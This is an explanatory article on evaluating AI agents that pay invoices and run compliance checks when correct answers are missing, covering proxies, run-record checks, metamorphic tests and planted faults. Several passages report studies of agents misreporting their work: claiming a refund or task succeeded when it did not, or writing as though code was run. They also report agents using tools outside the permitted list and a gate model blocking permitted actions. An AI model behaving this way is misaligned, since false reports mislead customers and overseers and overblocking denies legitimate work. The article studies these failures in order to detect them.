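# Evaluating AI agents on enterprise workflows when no ground-truth labels exist

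## The work these agents do and why the correct answers are missing

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools that let it look up records and take actions as well as write text. Companies give agents office work that follows written procedures, such as matching suppliers' invoices to orders, checking new clients against compliance rules, approving expenses, and deciding whether to stop a payment. Evaluating an agent means finding out how often its decisions are correct and in which cases they are wrong. The usual method compares each decision with a *ground-truth label*, the recorded correct answer for that case. Programmers can often do this easily because they can run tests on the code. An accounts-payable department, the office that pays a company's suppliers, usually cannot, because it knows what the agent did with every invoice but has no record of the correct decision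 for most of them.

### One invoice, from inbox to payment

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for 100 office chairs at $200 each. The agent extracts the supplier's name, the invoice and order numbers, the quantities and the prices. If it misreads a digit, every later step can be wrong, even if its reasoning is sound.

Next the agent compares the invoice with two records the company created. The purchase order lists what the company agreed to buy and at what price, and the goods receipt lists what the warehouse received. *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation*, a page in Microsoft's finance software manual, defines any difference among these documents as a matching discrepancy. Comparing all three is called a *three-way match*, which Workday's finance software manual describes as the most common method. When there are no goods to receive, companies leave out the receipt and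 do a two-way match.

Many companies accept small differences between an order and its invoice. If the order gives $200 a chair and the invoice charges $206, the total is 3% over, and they would rather pay than dispute it. They set a tolerance in the software. An example in Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* allows a 10% difference in price totals. A single invoice can break several tolerances at once, for instance when the price is 15% too high and ten chairs never arrived.

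Whether an invoice matches its goods receipt can depend on when the software checks. SAP's *Supplier invoice blocked or in error due to missing goods receipt* describes invoices that reach the system before anyone has posted the delivery. The software compares 100 chairs with zero and can block the invoice, although the chairs may already be in the warehouse. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test suite for general-purpose agents, includes a task with the reverse problem. An invoice matches at first, but a correction for rejected units changes the goods receipt while the agent is working, and the invoice no longer matches. A label for an invoice therefore needs a date, because a hold can be correct given one morning's records and turn out a day later to have been unnecessary.

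The agent also searches the supplier's earlier invoices for duplicates. *How C3 AI's Finance Team Automated Invoice Triage Inside Its SOX Controls* (Levi, 2026) describes an agent system that the software company C3 AI runs on its own supplier invoices. One agent matches invoice lines to purchase orders, and another looks for invoices that a supplier has sent twice, including lightly edited resubmissions. C3 AI split the work because a single agent doing both did worse at each.

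The agent then either releases the invoice for payment or places a *payment hold* on it, which stops the money until someone has looked into the case. It can err by letting through an invoice it should have held (a *false release*) or holding one it should have let through (a *false hold*). A false hold wastes staff time and annoys a supplier, while a false release sends out money that the company may not fully recover. C3 AI therefore set its thresholds to favor leaving an invoice to a person over posting one in error.

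A compliance check works in much the same way. "Know your customer" rules require a bank to establish who a new client is. American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* describes this as rule-based work in which staff collect and validate data. An agent can gather the documents, apply the rules and either clear the client or pass the file to a person. The correct answer is harder to establish than with the chairs, because a physical count can't reveal money laundering.

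### Agents already in use

C3 AI's system was live by July 2026. When an analyst forwards an invoice, the system matches it, checks for duplicates and posts a draft to the company's purchasing software, usually within a few minutes. Levi says most invoices still go through a human, but gives no error rate.

In August 2026 the purchasing-software company Coupa reported in *Drive smarter spend strategies with AI* that its agent for assembling batches of payments ran 14 batches in its first five weeks, with 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. CFOtech US, a trade news site, attributes those batches to a single customer. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports that the agent does not send the money and that a person or a separate system must approve each release. Goldman Sachs was at an earlier stage, and PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Lets AI Agents Do Accounting and Compliance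 Work* describes the bank's agents for client vetting as tests.

Coupa's figures cover volume and savings (about $27 of AI credits against $2,000 of staff time in one week), but not how many of the 2,395 payments belonged in their batches. This seems to be normal. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents and a survey of practitioners about 86 deployed systems. Productivity was a reason for building the agent in 80% of cases and risk reduction in 12%. The paper suggests that this difference may be partly because answers are hard to verify, while the time a task takes is easy to measure.

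### Why nobody has the answers

The correct answers often arrive late, because payment errors come to light through disputes, audits and investigations, which take time. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in one real card-fraud system, only 1% of defrauded cards were out of action within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; for most it took up to a week or ten days. Cards are probably a favourable case, because cardholders read their statements and have good reason to complain, while a supplier who has been paid twice has less reason to. Some of the insurance agents that Pan and colleagues studied get feedback only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. By the time such labels arrive, the company may have changed the model or its instructions, so the labels describe an agent no longer in use.

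Staff investigate only the invoices that the agent holds, so the agent's own decisions determine which invoices get labels. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where nobody can observe what a defendant kept in jail before trial would have done if released. Missing invoice labels are easier to recover, because the order and the delivery are matters of fact and an auditor who goes back to a released invoice can often still establish whether it was right.

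Without some such check, the data alone cannot settle the matter, as Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves for automated payment decisions. The argument is short. Keep everything the company has observed fixed: the cases, the agent's scores and the labels that have come in so far. Now imagine one world in which every automated decision still awaiting a label is right, and another in which every one of them is wrong. Both worlds fit the data equally well, so a procedure that sees only the data must give the same verdict in both, and no guarantee it issues can hold in both. Even random audits of past decisions help only together with an assumption about how far the risk can have moved since. (Correcting for the cases nobody investigates is a subject for the discussion of human review.)

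Holds do not automatically produce good labels either. Mastering SAP's *Use a Three-Way Invoice Control Assessment to Reduce the Risk of Fraud* warns that in many companies unblocking invoices has become a mechanical routine. If a clerk clears forty holds without reviewing them, the log will contain forty apparent false holds but little evidence of whether the holds were justified.

**The policy is unclear, or experts disagree about it.** *TRACE* (2026), a paper on correcting the instructions given to agents, gives a worked example of an agent processing a $45,000 invoice. The agent's written procedure sends anything under $50,000 through the standard process. Company policy changed in October 2024 to require a procurement review above $25,000, but nobody updated the procedure. The agent finds that the invoice matches its order, ignores a database field that marks the supplier for procurement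 review, and carries on. It followed the procedure but violated the policy, so a reviewer has to choose between the two before labelling the result. Barbera (2026), in *The AP audit problem starts before the AI*, argues more generally that nobody can audit a process the organisation has not defined.

Staff may also depart from a clear policy. Ramp, a company whose agent approves employees' expenses, noticed that finance teams sometimes approve items that break their own rules. ZenML's *Building Trustworthy LLM Agents for Automated Expense Management* reports that Ramp had its own staff label a set of cases, using only the information available inside the system, because treating customers' approvals as correct could have biased the agent towards leniency. These labels are consistent, but they record what Ramp's reviewers thought the policy meant, which a customer's finance director might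 well dispute.

Similar conventions apply when paperwork is missing. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports an estimated $186 billion of improper federal payments for fiscal year 2025. That total includes payments that agencies counted as improper because they lacked the documents to tell either way, although some may have been proper.

**Human review takes too much staff time.** If people checked everything an agent did, the company would gain little from using it. Pan and colleagues found that some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data for a test set. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 15 worked without one. Checking live decisions also takes time from the analysts who handle the difficult cases. In Deng's simulations on three fraud datasets, people had to review between 24% and 46% of events, even assuming that fraud patterns didn't change. Those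 figures include checks made only to keep the evidence current.

These obstacles need different remedies. Waiting helps when outcomes arrive late, but not when nobody will ever look at the invoice. The company can pay reviewers to find hidden errors. If the company hasn't decided on a rule, neither waiting nor review will produce a label until someone with authority decides what the rule is.

### A payment agent with 10,000 invoices a month

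In a hypothetical example, a company's agent handles 10,000 invoices a month. It holds 500, 350 of them correctly, and releases the other 9,500, including 95 it should have held.

| | Should be held | Should be paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Agent releases | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 445 | 9,555 | 10,000 |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is (350 + 9,405) / 10,000, or 97.55%. A rule that never holds an invoice would score 95.55%, only two percentage points lower, because 9,555 of the 10,000 invoices should be paid. The share of bad invoices caught is a more useful measure. The agent catches 350 of 445, or about 79%, and lets the other 95 through.

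*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build and improve agents, includes an invoice-review task that scores the two quantities separately for this reason. Accuracy counts for 30% of the score and the share of bad invoices flagged for another 30%, because missing a bad invoice is the costly error in accounts-payable screening. But the benchmark has a correct answer for each of its 60 invoices, and the company has none for its 9,500 releases.

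The company can see the top row of the table. Its staff investigate the 500 held invoices and, assuming they investigate properly, find that 70% of the holds were justified. For the second row, the company knows only the total. The investigators would have found the same 70% if the agent had made no false releases, or 950 instead of 95. Accuracy would have been 98.5% with no false releases and 89% with 950, in which case the agent would have caught about 27% of the bad invoices.

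The share of justified holds is also a poor target. Suppose the company adjusts the agent to hold only the 100 most blatant cases, and all 100 holds are justified. The share rises from 70% to 100%, which looks like an improvement in the monthly report, but false releases rise from 95 to 345.

Checking every release would fill in the second row, but at ten minutes an invoice it would take almost 1,600 hours a month, roughly the work of ten full-time employees.

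### Three tasks that need different evidence

People who ask whether the agent works well may have different tasks in mind, and evidence that is ample for one task can be useless for another.

Someone who must *judge one case*, such as whether to release an invoice for payment today, needs evidence about that invoice before the payment is made. This could be the order, the receipt or a phone call to the warehouse. An overall error rate of 1% (95 of 9,500 releases) can't be used to identify which releases are wrong.

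Estimating the overall error rate takes far fewer labels than judging every case. The company can have people carefully check a random sample of releases. In a sample of 500, it should expect about five false releases but could easily find two or nine by chance, so the estimate will be rough. The company still won't know which of the other 9,000 releases are false.

It is even possible to bound the overall rate without a single certain label, given the right sort of noisy evidence. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, work out how for agents whose decisions are followed by experiments, such as a coding agent that changes a website and then measures how visitors react. Their unit of evidence is the e-value, a non-negative number computed from data that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. A large e-value therefore counts against the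 hypothesis. In the simplest version there are $M$ decisions, each with one e-value $e_i$ that tests the hypothesis "this decision was correct", and the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \max\left(\frac{1}{M} - w\,(e_i - 1),\; 0\right)$$

where $w$ is a non-negative weight fixed in advance. For a correct decision, $e_i$ averages at most 1, so its term averages at least $1/M$. For a wrong decision the term is at least zero. Added up, the terms average at least the true share of correct decisions, which makes the estimate an upper bound on the agent's quality. A matching construction gives a lower bound.

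This does not carry over easily to invoices. A website keeps getting visitors who each add evidence about the change, but an invoice for chairs produces no such stream. A second model could judge each decision instead, but its judgments come with no guarantee about their average, and Cho and colleagues warn that labels guessed by a language model can be badly biased even when the model is fairly accurate.

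To compare two versions of an agent, the company only needs to label the invoices on which they disagree, because any errors they share cancel out. Suppose a new version, run on the same 10,000 invoices without the power to act, makes the same decision as the old one in 9,800 cases. In each of the remaining 200, one version holds the invoice and the other releases it, so exactly one is right. If reviewers label those 200 and side with the new version 120 times, it makes 40 fewer errors a month than the old one. The company learns this without knowing how many errors either version makes in total. It would still want to know which errors have gone, since 40 fewer false holds are worth much less than 40 fewer false releases. The comparison also cannot reveal a bad invoice that both versions release.

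## What business rules, system records and later events can show

Some mistakes contradict the company's own records. If an agent pays an invoice whose lines don't add up to its total, a short program can find the error without anyone first establishing the correct decision. Other mistakes appear in the agent's log, or surface months later when a supplier complains. None of this evidence requires labels, but each kind reveals only some of the errors.

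### Rules the records must satisfy

An invoice for 100 chairs at $200 each must come to $20,000 before tax. When the agent posts it, double-entry bookkeeping requires two equal entries, one for the cost of the furniture and one for the debt to the supplier. If the amounts differ, there is an error. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) sorts errors in companies' financial statements into four kinds: wrong arithmetic, figures that disagree between statements, inconsistencies from year to year, and amounts of the wrong magnitude. Similar checks work on invoices, but some are less conclusive than others. A total that doesn't add up is an error, but a bill ten times the size of last month's may be a misplaced decimal point or a large order.

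A search for repeated invoice numbers catches an invoice that a supplier sends twice but misses one resubmitted with a character changed, so some systems compare several fields and accept near matches. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists this "fuzzy matching" among the jobs of its accounts-payable agents. A search within one supplier's history also fails if the company has registered the same supplier twice. Looser matching finds more duplicates but raises more false alarms. SPT (2025), the public transport body for the Glasgow area, investigated 609 matches from a national comparison of payroll and supplier payments and found no fraud or error. Its many regular payments to suppliers had looked like matches.

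Fraudsters sometimes pose as a supplier and ask for payment into a new bank account. The company can compare the account on each invoice with the one on file and require a phone call to the supplier when they differ. The comparison shows that the account has changed but not who asked for the change.

Approval limits are easy to check if they are current. In the *TRACE* example of an agent with an outdated threshold, the purchase order listed procurement approval as pending and had no bid reference. A rule against paying while any approval is pending would have blocked the payment, regardless of the threshold in the agent's instructions.

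Suppose the hypothetical company runs all these rules over its agent's 9,500 releases and finds 30 that break a rule. A clerk confirms that the records are accurate and the payments should not have gone out, so the company now knows of 30 false releases. It can't conclude that the other 9,470 are correct (in this example, 65 of them are not). The rules therefore give a minimum for the number of errors but no maximum.

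### Steps the agent took

A *run record* logs the inputs, tool calls, returned data, actions and final decision of one agent run. A program can search it for steps that the procedure requires. For example, the program can check whether the agent opened the goods receipt, looked up the order named on the invoice, and finished the duplicate search before posting the invoice.

These checks matter even when the decision is right. Most invoices should be paid, so an agent that released them all without opening any goods receipts would usually be right, but anyone who searched its run records would see on the first day that it had skipped the receipts.

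Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use run records to make four comparisons:

- what the agent told the customer, against the data it had retrieved
- what it said about policy, against the written policy
- what it did, against the policy
- what it claimed to have done, against its actual tool calls

(Reviewers can check an agent's written explanation of a decision in the same way.) Cao and colleagues added two requirements about serving the customer and tested three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks. Depending on the model and the setting, 27% to 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes broke at least one requirement. In retail, the benchmark gave Mistral-Large-3 a success rate of 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%. When only successes without violations were counted, Mistral-Large-3 fell to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking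 to 27%.

A language model made most of these judgments. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. But the violations vary greatly in severity, and an inaccurate sentence about policy disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does.

Following the steps doesn't guarantee the right answer either. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) asked research agents how many points the drivers older than 28 scored in a particular Formula 1 race, and graded each agent's process against a 12-item checklist. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for process but picked the wrong drivers and got the answer wrong. GPT-4.1 answered correctly but scored only 84. It lost points for adding up the total itself instead of using the code tool. One question isn't enough to rank the models, but this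 result is a good reason to report process and outcome separately.

### Whether the system changed as the agent reported

In the same test, a third model, o3-mini, wrote as though it had run code when it had not. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an engineering article from the software company Salesforce, describes a more serious version of this error, in which an agent tells a customer that it has processed a refund but never called the refund tool, and the invoice is still open. Evaluators can catch this by querying the billing system after the run. Salesforce's test suite passes a run only if the agent used the right tools in the right order with the right arguments, left the records in the intended state and changed nothing else. Without that last condition, an agent could pass by refunding the right invoice even if it also damaged another customer's record.

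Agents often report success when they have failed, at least in simulations. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs in which a program had compared the final database with the intended one. The agent claimed success in nearly half of its failures in the airline and retail tasks, but in 3% of its failures in telecoms. The simulated telecoms customer could also inspect the system, which may have made false claims harder to sustain, but Advani cautions that one such setting can't establish the cause.

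An agent sometimes can't tell whether its action worked. *AGIBenchmark* tests this by returning an ambiguous status the first time an agent tries to change a record. The change has gone through in half of these runs. Fifteen open-weight models completed 67 of 180 runs when the change had gone through and 14 of 180 when it had not, compared with 70 of 180 when the replies were clear. In 235 of the 310 runs where an agent received the ambiguous reply, it neither successfully looked up the record nor successfully retried the change. An agent that does neither fails if the change did not go through. Retrying without checking the record is no safer for a payment agent, because it may pay the supplier twice.

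A nightly comparison of the agent's reported payments with the bank's records would find both errors. Such comparisons are strongest when the agent can't write to the other record. For example, a supplier's monthly statement of what the company owes will still list an invoice that the agent marked as paid without sending the money.

### Correct results with faulty steps

In the IBM study *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026) measured how often an agent gets the right result through a faulty process. They tested two *skills*, written procedures that an agent follows with a set of tools. One skill divides a company's revenue among nine software applications in proportion to the computing resources each uses. The other also retrieves the applications' costs and calculates revenue per dollar of cost. They tested each skill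 with two versions of the instructions, two agent programs (Claude Code and Codex) and three models, and ran every combination ten times, for 240 trials in total.

Vo and colleagues generated the answer key with a separate script rather than writing it by hand. The script called the same live data sources as the agent, without relying on the agent's run, and calculated the expected figures. It also filled in details of the process checks, such as which servers the agent had to query and for which dates. The revenue skill had 104 checks and the cost skill 80. They estimate that in 80 of the 120 cost trials, a fixed answer key would have had at least one wrong figure because the live data kept changing. The script's figures can still differ from a correct agent's if the data changes between their calls. The script also can't detect errors in the data sources, since it depends on them too.

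The final figures were right in 175 of the 240 trials, but 162 of those 175 (93%) failed at least one other check. The revenue figure was right in all 120 revenue trials, and all 120 failed another check. Of the 55 cost trials with correct final figures, 42 failed another check.

| Kind of deviation | Trials affected, out of 162 |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent data or numbers | 106 |
| Missing step or required tool | 66 |
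| Tool outside the permitted list | 55 |
| Redundant calls or wrong number of calls | 43 |
| Wrong scope or filter | 13 |
| Wrong response format | 2 |
| Tool execution error | 1 |

The counts overlap because one trial could have several deviations.

By definition, the deviations did not affect the final figures in these 162 trials. In 11 of them, a broader check of the final state found another error, either in a different stored value or in the structure of the response. In the other 151, the only faults were in the intermediate steps.

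Some of those faults look harmless. For example, the tool outside the permitted list was sometimes just a utility belonging to the agent program, and all 162 trials are still flagged without that check. A fault in 24 of the 120 revenue trials looks riskier. The agent didn't read back the data it had stored, so it could have missed a failed write. Later steps in IBM's system use the same database, so an error there could spread, but the experiment stopped at the first step and did not grade severity.

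Several flags came from gaps in the instructions. For one server, a tool could return the memory use of the whole machine, but there was no sound way to divide it among the applications. The agent had to store zero to pass the test, but the instructions didn't cover this case. Vo and colleagues accept that a flagged run isn't necessarily defective. The 93% is therefore the share of correct runs, in one system with one portfolio of applications, that departed from the evaluators' version of the procedure. It doesn't measure how many of those runs could have caused harm.

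The checks were more clearly useful for comparing versions. With Codex and the model GPT-5.6-Sol, a shorter version of the revenue instructions lowered the average share of checks passed from 95% to 82%. The revenue figures stayed correct, so a test of those figures alone would have shown no difference.

### Operating figures and delayed outcomes

Companies also have figures on what happens after the agent decides. Each figure can serve as a *proxy measure*, an observable stand-in for correctness.

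The **override rate** is the share of the agent's decisions that staff overturn, and it is available as soon as they review a case. It measures disagreement between the agent and its reviewers. In the hypothetical company, staff who investigate all 500 holds overturn the 150 false ones, a rate of 30%. If they get busy and accept half of the holds unread, the rate falls to about 15%, although the agent is no better and some 75 suppliers are now waiting for money they should have received.

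*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Human inspectors also disproportionately miss rare errors (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026), so the fewer mistakes an agent makes, the harder each one may be to catch. Remedies in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* include auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the machine and having reviewers record their own judgment before they read the recommendation.

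The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for recording work that people and agents share, separates overrides that replace the agent's decision from those that keep it and improve the explanation. If a clerk rewrites the agent's note to a supplier but leaves the hold in place, counting the rewrite as an error would make the agent look worse than it is.

The **escalation rate**, the share of cases that the agent passes to a person, is available at once, and managers like it because it shows how much staff time the agent saves. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* reports that Ramp's agent fully handles more than 65% of the company's own expense approvals. That figure measures how much work the agent takes over, and it could rise because the agent became more accurate or because it failed to recognise hard cases. For example, an agent that holds 500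 of 10,000 invoices could cut its escalation rate from 5% to 1% by holding only the 100 most blatant cases, but if 250 of the other 400 were bad, it would let those through. Ramp tries to avoid rewarding missed escalations by accepting "unsure" as a valid answer from its agent.

Staff reopen a case when someone notices a problem after the agent has closed it, usually days or weeks later. The reopening rate therefore leaves out errors that nobody has noticed. If the agent falsely confirms a refund, for example, the customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive. The rate also falls if the company makes cases harder to reopen, or if suppliers start a new query instead.

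**Supplier disputes.** Suppliers mostly complain about money they haven't received, typically once a payment is overdue, so disputes reveal false holds much better than false releases. If the agent released every invoice, all 150 false holds would disappear and disputes would probably drop sharply, but false releases would rise from 95 to 445.

A supplier issues a credit note to reduce what a customer owes, for instance after overcharging. A note that arrives weeks after the agent released the invoice may mean the agent missed an overcharge, while one that follows a hold suggests the hold was justified. The company therefore has to link each note to a decision before counting it. Many notes concern returned goods or negotiated discounts, where the agent did nothing wrong. The total can also fall because the agent has stopped questioning overcharges and nobody is asking suppliers for credit.

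A recovery audit searches past payments for duplicates and other money that the company can reclaim. This comes closest to counting wrongly released payments directly, but it is slow. Scottish public bodies compare their payments every two years, and Audit Scotland asks them to submit at least three financial years of payment history. Auditors' incentives also affect what they look for. The White House's *Programs to Identify and Recover Erroneous Payments to Contractors* (2003) describes contracts that pay auditors a percentage of what they recover, which gives them more reason to pursue a few large duplicates than many small ones.

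The count also depends on how thoroughly people check. Audit Scotland's *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (2026) reports 260 duplicate supplier payments worth £1.1 million, up from 146 worth £0.8 million in the previous exercise. However, 37 of the 260 belonged to the previous exercise and appeared late because of delays in reviewing its matches. Counting them there reduces the increase from 78% to 22%, and Audit Scotland attributes some of the rise to better follow-up. A company that cut its audit budget would find fewer duplicates and appear to be improving.

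### Testing a proxy against labelled cases

To measure how accurate a proxy is, a company needs a *labelled sample*, a set of cases that people have reviewed to establish the correct answer. The company should draw these cases at random, so that they include some the proxy did not flag, and from a month old enough that late events have been recorded.

Suppose reviewers check 2,000 released invoices from six months ago and find 20 false releases. Credit notes had arrived for 6 of those 20 and for 60 of the 1,980 correct releases. About 9% of the releases with credit notes (6 of 66) were therefore false, compared with 1% of all releases. Checking invoices with credit notes is a sensible way to look for errors, even though it would miss 14 of the 20. With only 20 errors in the sample, the true share it would catch could plausibly be between about 15% and 52%.

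Credit notes are much worse at tracking the error rate. At these rates, a month's 9,500 releases lead to about 314 credit notes, of which only about 29 concern false releases. If false releases doubled from 95 to 190, the total would rise by 8% to about 339, but a busy month for returned goods could cause the same increase.

Advani ran a comparable test on a stronger proxy, a small program that predicts false success from the words in a run.

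| Share of runs flagged | False successes caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

The results carried over poorly to other kinds of work. Such a program can be scored by how often it ranks a randomly chosen false success above a real one, with 50% equal to guessing. A simple version scored 85% on new tasks from settings it had trained on, but only about 70% when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new setting raised the score to around 80%. A company that has tested a proxy on furniture invoices should probably test it again before relying on it for consulting fees.

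An evaluation should also look at each kind of case separately. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank BMO maintains an agent that checks mortgage applicants' financial documents. A change to the agent's instructions is rejected if the pass rate in any one category falls by more than a set tolerance, because gains on routine cases can hide losses elsewhere. An overall override rate can hide such losses too.

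Even a proxy that passes these tests can stop tracking errors once managers set targets for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. If the accounts-payable team must keep overrides below 10% of holds, it could improve the agent, but accepting doubtful holds or setting the agent to hold only blatant cases would be quicker. A labelled sample from before the target can't show that the override rate still tracks errors, so the company needs to label a new sample after introducing the target.

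Training can have the same effect even when nobody is trying to game the figure. Accounting Today's *Ramp releases AI agents for expense approvals, analytics* reports that Ramp shows customers how often people ignore, disagree with or follow its agents, and that these responses help train the agents. An agent that learns from lenient approvers may become lenient too, and overrides would then fall because the agent and its reviewers make the same mistakes. Ramp's separately reviewed cases help protect against this.

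### Where the rules run out

If a rule is right and the records are up to date, a decision that breaks the rule is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. Vo and colleagues cite an earlier project, AgentEval, in which 47 hand-written rules caught 58% of the failures that human annotators had identified. More rules would presumably have caught more failures, but someone has to think of each rule first.

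Another problem is that companies tend to use agents for cases that no rule settles, because ordinary software can handle the others cheaply. Ramp recommends language models for ambiguous problems where simple heuristics don't work. In the invoice task of *AppSci-Bench*, the builder has to get the decision rule from the customer, because it isn't provided and the examples leave out several types of fault. BMO's document checks include a category for edge cases that policy does not explicitly cover. Shu and colleagues put a third of their test cases in this category, but they chose that share for balance, so it doesn't indicate how often such cases arise. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect violations of unwritten norms that experts follow.

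Business rules are less useful for evaluating an agent that applies them before it releases an invoice. Running the same rules again will find few errors, because the agent has already held the invoices that break them. The remaining false releases are mostly ones the rules can't detect. For example, a consultant's invoice for 100 hours might match its order, stay within the approval limit, list the right bank account and duplicate no other invoice. If the consultant worked only 60 hours, no record in the payment system contradicts the invoice, so someone has to ask the manager who commissioned the work.

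## Test cases whose correct answer is known by construction

The payment system doesn't show whether the consultant worked 100 hours, but an evaluator can create an invoice and know without investigating how the agent should handle it. For example, if the evaluator copies a correct invoice and doubles one price, the agent should hold the copy. Evaluators get such labels by altering real cases, planting faults among live ones, or simulating a whole company. These labels take little work to produce, but they apply to invoices the company never received.

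### Altering a real case

A *test oracle* is a way to determine whether a program's output is right, and software testers often don't have one. *Metamorphic testing*, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Chen, works without one by comparing related runs. The tester runs the program on a case, changes the case in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct output, and runs it again. If the second output doesn't relate to the first as predicted, something is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the right output for either case. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, recommends the method for language models because labelled test data rarely scales.

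Four such tests for the payment agent are:

| Change to a real case | Correct result | What would spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the invoice's lines | Same decision as before | Altering a quantity or price by accident |
| Raise a price above tolerance | Hold | Raising the price on the order too |
| Resubmit a paid invoice | Hold | Choosing an invoice whose payment the bank returned |
| Rename the supplier in every record | Same decision as before | Leaving the old name on the order or bank file |

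Suppose the company reorders the lines on 200 real invoices and the agent changes its decision on 12. The order of the lines can't affect whether an invoice should be paid, so exactly one decision in each of those 12 pairs is wrong. The agent has therefore made at least 12 errors in 400 decisions, or 3%. There could be many more, because the agent may have made the same mistake twice in any of the other 188 pairs. The price and resubmission tests reveal more because they give the altered invoice a label.

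However, an agent that held every invoice would pass all four tests. The company also needs tests where the agent should release the invoice after a change, such as correcting the price on an invoice with no other fault. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) similarly requires agents to react to some changes and ignore others in simulated procurement, scheduling and resource-allocation workflows. It changes a relevant fact, then eligibility or ordering, then irrelevant metadata, and finally reverses or adjusts something.

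*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) shows that a test with only forbidden actions can be misleading. The study tested two models as gates, which decide whether a banking agent's proposed action may go ahead. Each of 36 scenarios came in a permitted version, a forbidden version and one with evidence missing. One gate, which picks from a fixed list of verdicts, approved none of the forbidden actions in 106 decisions, but it also blocked 40 of 107 permitted actions and approved 36 of 108 that lacked evidence. The other gate, which used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved 2 of 103 forbidden actions, all 106 permitted ones and 6 of 107 that lacked evidence. Testing only forbidden actions would have ranked the first gate higher, although the second is better for most purposes.

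AI systems often change their decisions when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial document-reading services the same 1,000 cases as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV files. On average, the decision differed between at least two formats in 41% of all cases and 62% of those about credit-card clients. The models are old now (GPT-4o was one of them), and the services sometimes changed their decisions even on identical files, so format didn't cause all of these differences. But format clearly had an effect, since average accuracy on one set of health and demographic records was 93% with plain text and 68% with CSV.

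Average accuracy can hide the problem. The Anthropic service in that study answered about 55% of medical questions correctly from Markdown and 57% from JSON, but its answers differed on 16% of them. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) found the same pattern when it made harmless edits to software configuration files. Overall scores moved by less than 0.6 percentage points, but individual decisions flipped, even for models that always repeated their answer on an unedited file. (Evaluators also reword cases to measure how stable an agent is, which is a different purpose.)

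### Planting faults among live cases

A company can also put faulty invoices into the live queue and count how many the agent holds. An evaluator makes them by copying invoices that reviewers have confirmed as correct and adding one fault to each. The payment system has to block these invoices at a later step so that the company doesn't pay any that the agent misses.

Suppose the evaluator plants 50 faults and the agent catches 40, or 80%. Another 50 faults of the same sort would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, is

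$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share caught, $n$ is the number planted, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat{p} = 0.8$ and $n = 50$, it runs from 67% to 89%.

If natural faults are as hard to find as planted ones, the company can estimate how many bad invoices the agent misses. Its staff have confirmed that 350 of the month's holds were justified. If those are 80% of all bad invoices, there were about 438 bad invoices and the agent released 88 of them. The ends of the interval around that 80% give 44 and 173 released. The true number released in this example is 95, so the method works well here, and it costs the company almost nothing.

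But the interval covers only sampling error among planted faults. If the agent catches just 60% of natural faults, it releases about 233 bad invoices, far outside the interval. The catch rate also depends on the mix of faults. Suppose the agent caught all 25 planted price errors but only 15 of 25 duplicates with an altered invoice number. If four fifths of the real bad invoices are altered duplicates, its true catch rate is 68%. Reporting a separate rate for each type of fault helps, although each rate is then based on fewer cases.

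In at least one field, planted faults are easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on reviewing code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 bugs that a program had planted by changing a single operator. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easy to see, whereas the real bugs were written by language models and sit inside code that looks right. The rate at which the models rejected correct code barely changed. Invoices may be different, since many real invoice errors are clumsy and an evaluator could easily plant subtler ones. The experiment is a reason to check whether planted errors are easier to find in a given workflow, but its figures can't be used to adjust scores from other workflows.

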